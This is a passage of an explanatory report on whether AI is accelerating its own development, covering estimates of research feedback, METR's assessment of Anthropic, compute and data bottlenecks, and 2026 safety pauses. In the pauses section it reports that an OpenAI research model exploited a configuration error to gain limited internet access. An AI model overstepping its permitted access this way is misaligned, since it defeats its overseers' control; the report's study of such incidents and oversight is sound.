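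In the model, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of software progress and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. If the limit is a ten-billion-fold improvement, that happens once software has improved about 46-fold. Progress then slows, though it is still very fast.

In this middle case, the transition would be sudden mainly because so much research labour arrives at once, and the feedback adds little speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable but think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Because of diminishing returns, software progress becomes only 8 times as fast in their middle estimate. If software had been doubling every 3 months, it would now double about every 11 days. The feedback then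 shortens the doubling time only to about 10 days before *r* falls below 1.

That jump would be less abrupt if earlier AI systems had already made the easiest improvements. Allowing for uncertainty in all the numbers, Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

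Progress could also stall long before software reaches any ultimate limit. Cunningham and colleagues show how AI might cause a "growth spurt" by improving only part of the process. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps, each using half the computing power. If AI improved one step until it needed no computing power, the whole process would be only twice as efficient, and any further gain would have to come from the other step. Some steps also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

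AI might also get better at AI research and little else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could then progress quickly in software development and mathematics but slowly at work whose results are hard to check. A narrow acceleration could still spread to other work, for example if AI found a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

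### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can yet measure *r* in a company that has fully automated its research, so researchers estimate it from past research by humans. If the doubling time of software stays roughly constant while the research workforce grows, *r* is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson and Houlden think the best data are on computer vision. *Estimating idea production* (2024), a study by Epoch AI researchers, points to a value of about 1.4 in that field, meaning that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research effort.

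Davidson and Houlden make a series of adjustments to get from this figure to an estimate for a fully automated AI company. They follow the method of a 2025 report that Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth for Forethought, a research organisation.

| What the estimate takes into account | r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
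| Models improve further after their main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines, which open up new easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The result is only 0.2 above the threshold, and every adjustment is larger than that. The first adjustment doubled *r* because toy experiments suggested multiplying it by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The final estimate would be about 1.0 with 1.7 and about 1.5 with 2.5. The authors give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. This is good evidence that a value above 1 is possible, but it hardly favours a value above 1 over one below it.

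Cunningham and colleagues get a similar value from a shorter calculation. They assume that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance fell by two-thirds a year, which means software became three times as efficient each year. Research effort, counting both staff and computing power for experiments, also roughly tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort gives an *r* of 1. But the estimate of software progress dates from 2024, and other estimates in their review range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If research effort tripled every year, those would give values of *r* from about 0.4 to 2.1.

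### Is the loop strong enough yet?

An *r* of 1 would put full automation right at the threshold, but AI companies still depend on human researchers, so better software doesn't yet raise research effort in proportion. Whether the loop can sustain itself now therefore also depends on how much a better model increases research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure models with Epoch AI's capabilities index and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

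They then compare this threshold with the record since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If that estimate is right and AI gave them no help in February 2025, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

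Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not strong enough to sustain itself and that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Naam (2026) uses their model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the simple calculation above, that would mean a productivity gain of only 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, so Naam's range is plausible, although not all of these workers were AI researchers and they may have misjudged their own speed.

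The average since 2025 could also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think each extra point on the index now adds more to research than it used to, just as going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers find the models much more useful than before, but it doesn't show how much more they discover. In a METR note, two of the Cunningham team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

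Better models also bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which produce better models. Estimates of *r* leave out this economic loop because they hold computing power fixed. In the full version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add the loop's strength to that of the software loop, so the two together could pass the threshold even if neither does on its own. The researchers expect the economic loops to be slower.

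### Weak and strong recursion

The policy writer Dean Ball distinguishes weak from strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. Strong recursion requires a technology that can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball knows of no historical case. Human generations don't qualify because, although each builds on the knowledge of the last, parents don't design better brains for their children.

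Weak recursion doesn't have to lead to an explosion, because each improvement can lead to a smaller one. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software enables enough extra research to produce another 0.5%, which then produces 0.25%, and so on. The total approaches 2%. If each improvement led to another of equal or greater size, the total would have no limit. Yudkowsky described the same threshold in an early post, *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality*, where an AI that "reaches k > 1" sets off a cascade. He thought such an AI wouldn't get stuck at the level of a very smart human, but he gave no measurements of *k* in the post.

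A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. If each improvement leads to another half its size, progress eventually runs at twice the rate that growth in staff and computing power would produce on its own. It stays at that rate as long as those inputs keep growing at the same pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thinks perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress was due to AI. That would mean AI made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast, which a loop 40% as strong as the threshold could eventually produce. The loop would have to be stronger if much of its effect was still to come, but we can't tell from a single measurement whether it was.

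METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster at well-specified tasks. Ball reads this as clear evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, and he suspects that people still do much of the specifying. He thinks weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any seen so far, but he opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI. Ball works at OpenAI, which has an interest in that question, though he writes that the views are his own.

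His distinction is about who directs the research, while the threshold is about how much each improvement adds, so either could be crossed without the other. An AI company could hand all of its research to AI and still see progress slow because *r* was below 1, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Progress could also keep accelerating while a fixed group of people set the goals, if better models kept making them more productive. A company in that position could truthfully say that humans were in charge of its research even after a sudden transition had begun.

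## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI has probably begun to speed up its own development at Anthropic. METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that the main reason was probably its researchers' use of AI. METR had internal data, including scores for unreleased models, so it could see progress that public benchmarks had missed. But before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Other companies' publications don't show a comparable speed-up.

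### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR carried out the assessment between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its internal models, data on headcount and computing power, and surveys in which staff rated how much AI helped them. METR also saw how much code staff produced and how much the company spent on running AI agents. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of its roughly 15 interviews with key staff, which left out some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive to share.

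METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data. Its staff hadn't expected to find much. Research runs into diminishing returns, and AI progress has depended heavily on adding computing power, so METR thought a clear acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that this had happened, but some disagreement remained. Their conclusion is more credible because it went against their expectations.

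### How much faster?

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's comparison that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Other ways of calculating give quite different answers.

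| Estimate | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The 95% interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for possible flaws in the main method. The range across methods is wider, and its lower end implies hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgement is a little higher than the main estimate, presumably because it also draws on evidence that METR couldn't publish.

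The 1.4 is the hardest number in the table to explain. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would account for part of the apparent speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing its models with theirs would understate its recent progress. METR did not reach a conclusion.

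Much also depends on three models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express reports that they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out the argument that Anthropic made one unusually good model and then went back to its old pace. He was always sceptical of that argument, but someone who looked only at public models could make it. Anthropic had calculated that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead, but the later Opus 4.7 was only one point above it.

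Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a document released with the model, had already put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). About six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5. The rising estimates are what one would expect if progress were still speeding up, but they could also mean that each new model made the same increase in the rate easier to detect. METR's main finding fits a rate that doubled once and then stayed there just as well as one that keeps rising.

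METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general progress. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the AECI has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice. The reliance on checkable tasks seems the most serious problem, because the models did much worse when METR gave them work that needs judgement.

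### What caused the speed-up?

Anthropic bought more chips, but that alone does not explain why the line got steeper. AI companies have multiplied their computing power year after year, and growth of that kind produces a steady rise on an index like the AECI. Computing power could explain the steeper line only if it had grown faster than before, and METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not.

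This rules out less than it may seem to, because AI agents that help with research also run on chips. Part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI therefore depends on what Anthropic spends on running its agents. If the company couldn't get more chips for them, it would probably lose some of the benefit, however good its models were.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that other causes, such as a hiring spree, a large new set of data or a research breakthrough, may have started the speed-up but can't account for a whole year of faster progress. A breakthrough, for example, lifts the next model above the trend, but progress then returns to its old rate unless another follows. METR thinks that such causes mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

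With that share, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The two ends of METR's range give about 1.2 and 2.1 times.

The 80% is also the figure that outsiders are least able to check. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version. The public case consists mostly of staff reports and an argument by elimination, which is weak if it leaves out plausible alternatives. METR writes that much of the full evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even seeing all of it might not settle the matter.

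Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions. In September 2026 the company reported that, by its own automation index, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But people still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The 26% may also leave out the tasks that matter most to the next model.

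### Why 12 times the productivity isn't 12 times the progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found. Those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The numbers came partly from informal Slack polls, and METR regarded them as very weak evidence. Infobae explains that staff had put little effort into their answers and that one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

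Amdahl's law shows how large the difference can be. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument about programs of which only some parts can run faster, but it applies to any process with several necessary steps:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here *f* is the share of the original time taken up by work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 55 days of that work 12 times as fast. Those 55 days shrink to less than 5, but the other 45 remain, so the project takes about 50 days and is only about twice as fast overall.

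| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 55% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 90% | 4 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 100% | 6 | 12 | no limit |

In the 55% row, going from 6 to 12 times as fast raises the company's overall speed by less than a tenth. The doubling in what staff reported between Mythos 5 and the newer model may therefore have made little difference to Anthropic's progress. Moving down a column, which raises the share, has a much larger effect. At 12 times as fast, going from 55% to 90% would take the company from twice its original speed to almost six times.

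The remaining work includes waiting for training runs to finish, and how long they take depends on the chips, not on how quickly someone wrote the code. Amdahl's law slightly understates the possible speedup here because it assumes that the mix of work stays the same. Researchers who can write code with almost no effort may run many small experiments instead of one large one, or plan the next experiment while they wait.

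### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra works in the other direction, from the company's speed to the speed of its researchers, and allows for that kind of rearrangement. She starts from the fact that better software is only one source of progress, the other being more computing power for training. If software supplied a share *w* of the earlier progress and computing power kept growing as before, software has to improve *m* times as fast to double the total:

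(1 − w) + w × m = 2, so m = 1 + 1/w

If *w* is two-thirds, *m* is 2.5, and if *w* is a half, *m* is 3. This matches the range Cotra considers reasonable, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Finding better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of progress grows with the square root of each. With the same computing power, the company then needs 4 times the labour to go twice as fast and 9 times the labour to go three times as fast.

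Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same progress takes more work after several months at the higher pace, and Cotra arrives at a gain of roughly 10 times. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

This is close to the 12 times that the staff reported. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but it deserves less weight than she gives it because both numbers are uncertain. Her model would have fitted staff estimates of 6 times almost as well, and other reasonable assumptions would have changed her own figure a lot.

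People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, software developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show that today's models slow anyone down, but it does show that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. Staff may also overestimate the labour AI saves by counting work that nobody would otherwise have done. The Decoder describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge said that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic saved that labour only if it would otherwise have paid someone to do the work.

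Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that this increase implies coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, under every standard economic model he tried. But the result assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. In a discussion of Kwa's note, one commenter said that, in their experience, easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as they used to. In that case, much of the extra code goes into ideas that fail.

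### What Anthropic disclosed

Whether the figure is above or below 2 matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. According to Rodriguez, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

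In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

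In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

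In May, before the review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed.

By early November, Anthropic had changed its position, stating in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Whether it had depends on the baseline, because the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate, while METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, a 1.9-fold acceleration by METR's measure would be about 1.6-fold by the policy's.

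Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of the conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy.

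The share sale Anthropic planned for later that month makes this evidence harder to interpret. A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe its technology is improving faster than anyone else's, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. Yet its August report had understated the acceleration, the opposite of what you would expect from a company trying to impress investors. A company also has a reason to report a low number when a higher one could cross a safety threshold.

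Outside reviewers have since gained more access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that under a separate arrangement, announced in October, six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Experts quoted in the article still worry about the evaluators' independence, since the companies choose who evaluates them. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena the full report, which is about 100 pages long.

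### Is it happening anywhere else?

OpenAI's figures show heavy use of AI without a matching increase in progress. Its agents' daily output per researcher rose elevenfold, but its internal capabilities index has gained only 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is at most 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend for the whole industry. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may already have been progressing faster than the industry before then, but the gain appears to be far short of a doubling. One possible reason is that most of the agents' extra work is in the part of research that was never the main constraint on progress.

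Naam's critique is harder to reconcile with METR's result. He calculated that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. If so, each improvement leads to another at most a fifth of its size, and AI can make progress at most 1.25 times as fast. METR's central figures imply that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. The two agree only near the bottom of METR's range, where total progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI's contribution is a speedup of about 1.2 times.

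His other main argument is that AI's time horizons in real research are only minutes long and, at OpenAI, have grown far more slowly than benchmarks suggest. METR measured how fast scores rise on well-specified tasks, so this doesn't contradict its results.

But if Naam is right about real research, the speed-up at Anthropic may not last. In Cotra's model, the company needs more and more help from AI just to keep its present pace. If AI systems keep improving on scored tasks but not at the messy work of deciding what to try, they would eventually stop providing that increase.

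## What could slow or prevent a sudden transition?

AI's help with AI research could stop growing for several reasons. The extra research might run short of computing power for experiments, or the world might not build chips and power plants fast enough. AI might improve only at work that a computer can score. Companies and governments might choose to slow development, as OpenAI and Anthropic each briefly did in 2026.

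Some of these limits lengthen the gap before a transition, while others slow the transition itself. A six-week pause today would delay the start of a transition by at most six weeks and wouldn't make it any slower. If there were too little computing power for experiments, AI might still take over research on schedule, but progress would then speed up much less than expected. A founder could use a longer gap to carry out an existing plan, and would have more time to change that plan if the transition were slower.

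### Can more AI researchers replace more chips?

Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation would multiply research labour by 900. If the supply of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have one nine-hundredth as much computing power for experiments. Researchers could partly make up for that by choosing experiments more carefully and running them on smaller models. But some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers would eventually have to run tests on large models, which use more computing power.

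Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the usual formula σ is constant:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *F* is effective research effort, *K* is computing power for research, *L* is research labour (human or AI) and γ is the weight on computing power. When chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of chips to researchers by σ%. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

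Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1. If σ is 0.5 and *K* stays at 1, the formula simplifies to 2/(1 + 1/L). As *L* grows, 1/L shrinks towards zero, so adding researchers can at most double research effort. If σ is 2, the formula becomes ((1 + √L)/2)², which grows without limit as *L* grows.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
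| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 900 | almost 2 | 30 | 240 |
| unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

Cotra uses the middle column to estimate what a doubling implies about researchers. Any σ below 1 produces a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. At a σ of 0.8, it is 16 times the original effort, so the transition could still be sudden even though the acceleration wouldn't last.

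Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to recursive self-improvement. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Even a fixed team of humans would then make accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

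Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that σ came out at 2.6. But they also tried a version that counts experiments near the size of the best models at the time instead of raw computing power. Because those models kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and σ came out at −0.1. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

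The two versions point in opposite directions, and neither is reliable. The whole dataset has 27 points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company can run never changed, so the data can hardly show how companies respond when it does. The first version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right.

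Much depends on whether AI becomes better than people at using experiments on small models to predict how a large one will behave. To remove the ceiling in the second version, AI would have to keep getting better at this as the number of AI researchers grows. More efficient algorithms don't help. They make experiments cheaper, but they also make the leading models more powerful for the same money, so a company can still afford only the same number of full-size tests.

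*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, suggests that progress could also be limited if companies have to train each new model from scratch. If training takes three months, a company can produce at most four generations a year, however clever its AI researchers are. Between generations, those researchers could still improve a finished model's tools and later training. The talk concludes that no single bottleneck is decisive and that dramatically faster progress is a real possibility.

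### Enough chips to run the researchers

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates whether software progress could provide enough of these AI researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. Its model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Improving capability alone would spread the same chips over more tasks, while improving efficiency alone would leave progress limited by the tasks that still need people. Whether progress keeps accelerating therefore depends on the slower of the two.

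In Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year and research staff by about 2.4. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The other published estimates he lists have central values ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

Capability looks like less of a problem, with a ratio of 3.45. Tadepalli gets this number by assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, and that AI research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's test. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. These assumptions are generous, given how often models fail at short tasks in real research, but he would have to be wrong by a factor of more than three before capability became the tighter limit.

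Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the runs with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth, but in none of those with the slowest fifth. The value of σ matters much less here, so the result is not very sensitive to his figure of 0.61, which he borrowed from a model of the whole economy.

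His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it overestimates acceleration if Whitfill and Wu's second version is closer to the truth. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would hit a major bottleneck within the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that the company redacted the analysis behind that finding. A limit that doesn't slow progress when AI multiplies researchers' labour by 10 could also do so when AI multiplies it by 900.

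### Memory, power and data centres

More chips would ease both problems, but AI companies can't get them quickly. A data centre needs processors, memory chips, electricity and a building, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Memory, power and finished data centres are all scarce, and new chip factories and power plants usually take years to build. Better AI software does little to speed up construction. Tadepalli therefore treats the number of chips as fixed during an intelligence explosion.

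Chip shortages matter before a transition because much of today's progress comes from adding chips. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* guesses that software drove about half of progress over five years. If growth in computing power drove the rest, and shortages halved that growth, progress would slow by a quarter. A capability that was two years away would then take two years and eight months. The delay would be longer if the shortages also slowed software research. The investor Elad Gil thinks scarce computing power will delay a breakaway until 2028.

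During a chip shortage, a company that believed its AI could do most of its research could still move chips from serving paying customers to running that research. It would lose revenue, which limits how long it could continue, but it wouldn't have to wait for a new factory. If software kept improving during the shortage, a later wave of new chips could make the transition more sudden. A shortage is therefore better evidence for a longer gap than for a gradual transition.

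### Work that a computer can't score

Even with plenty of chips, automated research may improve only what it can measure. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that beats people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed expects AI systems doing research in an isolated data centre to push up their test scores without getting much better at work in the outside world.

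He starts from the claim that AI models get good at what they can practise. This would explain why a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. AI companies now create much of this practice by hand. At Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks, an engineer spends about a week building a task that fixes a single failure in a leading model.

Reed thinks the material AI would need for practice doesn't exist for most jobs. Programmers have published a vast amount of code, which is a record of the work itself, but for other jobs the internet mostly has descriptions and advice. He says there is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning founders don't publish each step of a funding round the way programmers share code. He compares the usual training of language models to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. More efficient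 algorithms might learn from much less data, but they would still need some.

Reed also doubts that simulations could supply what is missing. AI researchers can't tell whether a simulated task is realistic if they don't yet understand the real one. Tests can mislead even in coding, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known benchmark. Markets pose a deeper problem, because no simulation can reveal whether customers will buy a new product before they have the chance to choose it.

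The same weakness may slow AI research. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they did not abandon approaches that were obviously fruitless. One experiment is weak evidence about how often agents fail this way.

Reed's argument is weakest where it relies on automated researchers being isolated. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell their models to customers in many industries, so their automated researchers would have access to far more than a set of benchmarks. One reader replied to his essay that companies could start with industries where deployment is easy, such as online software. The reader also noted that models sometimes suddenly get better at generalising after enough training. If that happened, AI wouldn't need to practise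 each job separately. Reed accepts that AI companies could also gather data by running their own businesses or paying workers to wear cameras, but he expects this to be slow and expensive.

Another reply is that automated researchers only need to invent a way for AI to learn on the job, as people do. Reed answers that they couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without varied problems to test it on. The researchers would have quite a few such problems, including software, mathematics, games and whatever their customers allowed them to use. Nobody knows whether a method that learned quickly on those would also learn quickly in a hospital or a sales team.

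METR's November finding that models do much worse at work needing judgement fits the account Reed gave in May 2026. He is probably right that AI wouldn't master every other job as soon as it had automated AI research. But we can infer little from that about how long the other jobs would take, and a method for learning on the job could let AI master them quickly. His argument is a reason to expect a longer period between automated AI research and AI that outdoes experts at all desk work, but not a longer wait for automated AI research itself, which depends mostly on work that computers can score. After AI research is automated but before AI outdoes those experts, AI companies might want start-ups' detailed records of real work more than their software.

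### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed work on new models for the sake of safety.

| When | Company | Work delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| From 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models | 11 days |
| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

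OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that the August pause didn't cover all research, training or products. The company continued smaller runs of reinforcement learning, which improves a model by giving it feedback on its behaviour, but kept its largest planned run on hold.

The September pause was short but broader. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI had stopped internal inference, so its staff couldn't run the leading models as usual. The pause would therefore have reduced AI help with research as well as stopping training. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came at a "real competitive cost". Training resumed on 1 October.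 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

Both pauses delayed capability work by days or weeks. OpenAI's new safeguards may delay it more. They add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for some parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If training became 2.5 times as efficient each year, software progress would need about ten weeks to make up for that. Progress would then continue at its old rate, so even this longer delay would only lengthen the gap.

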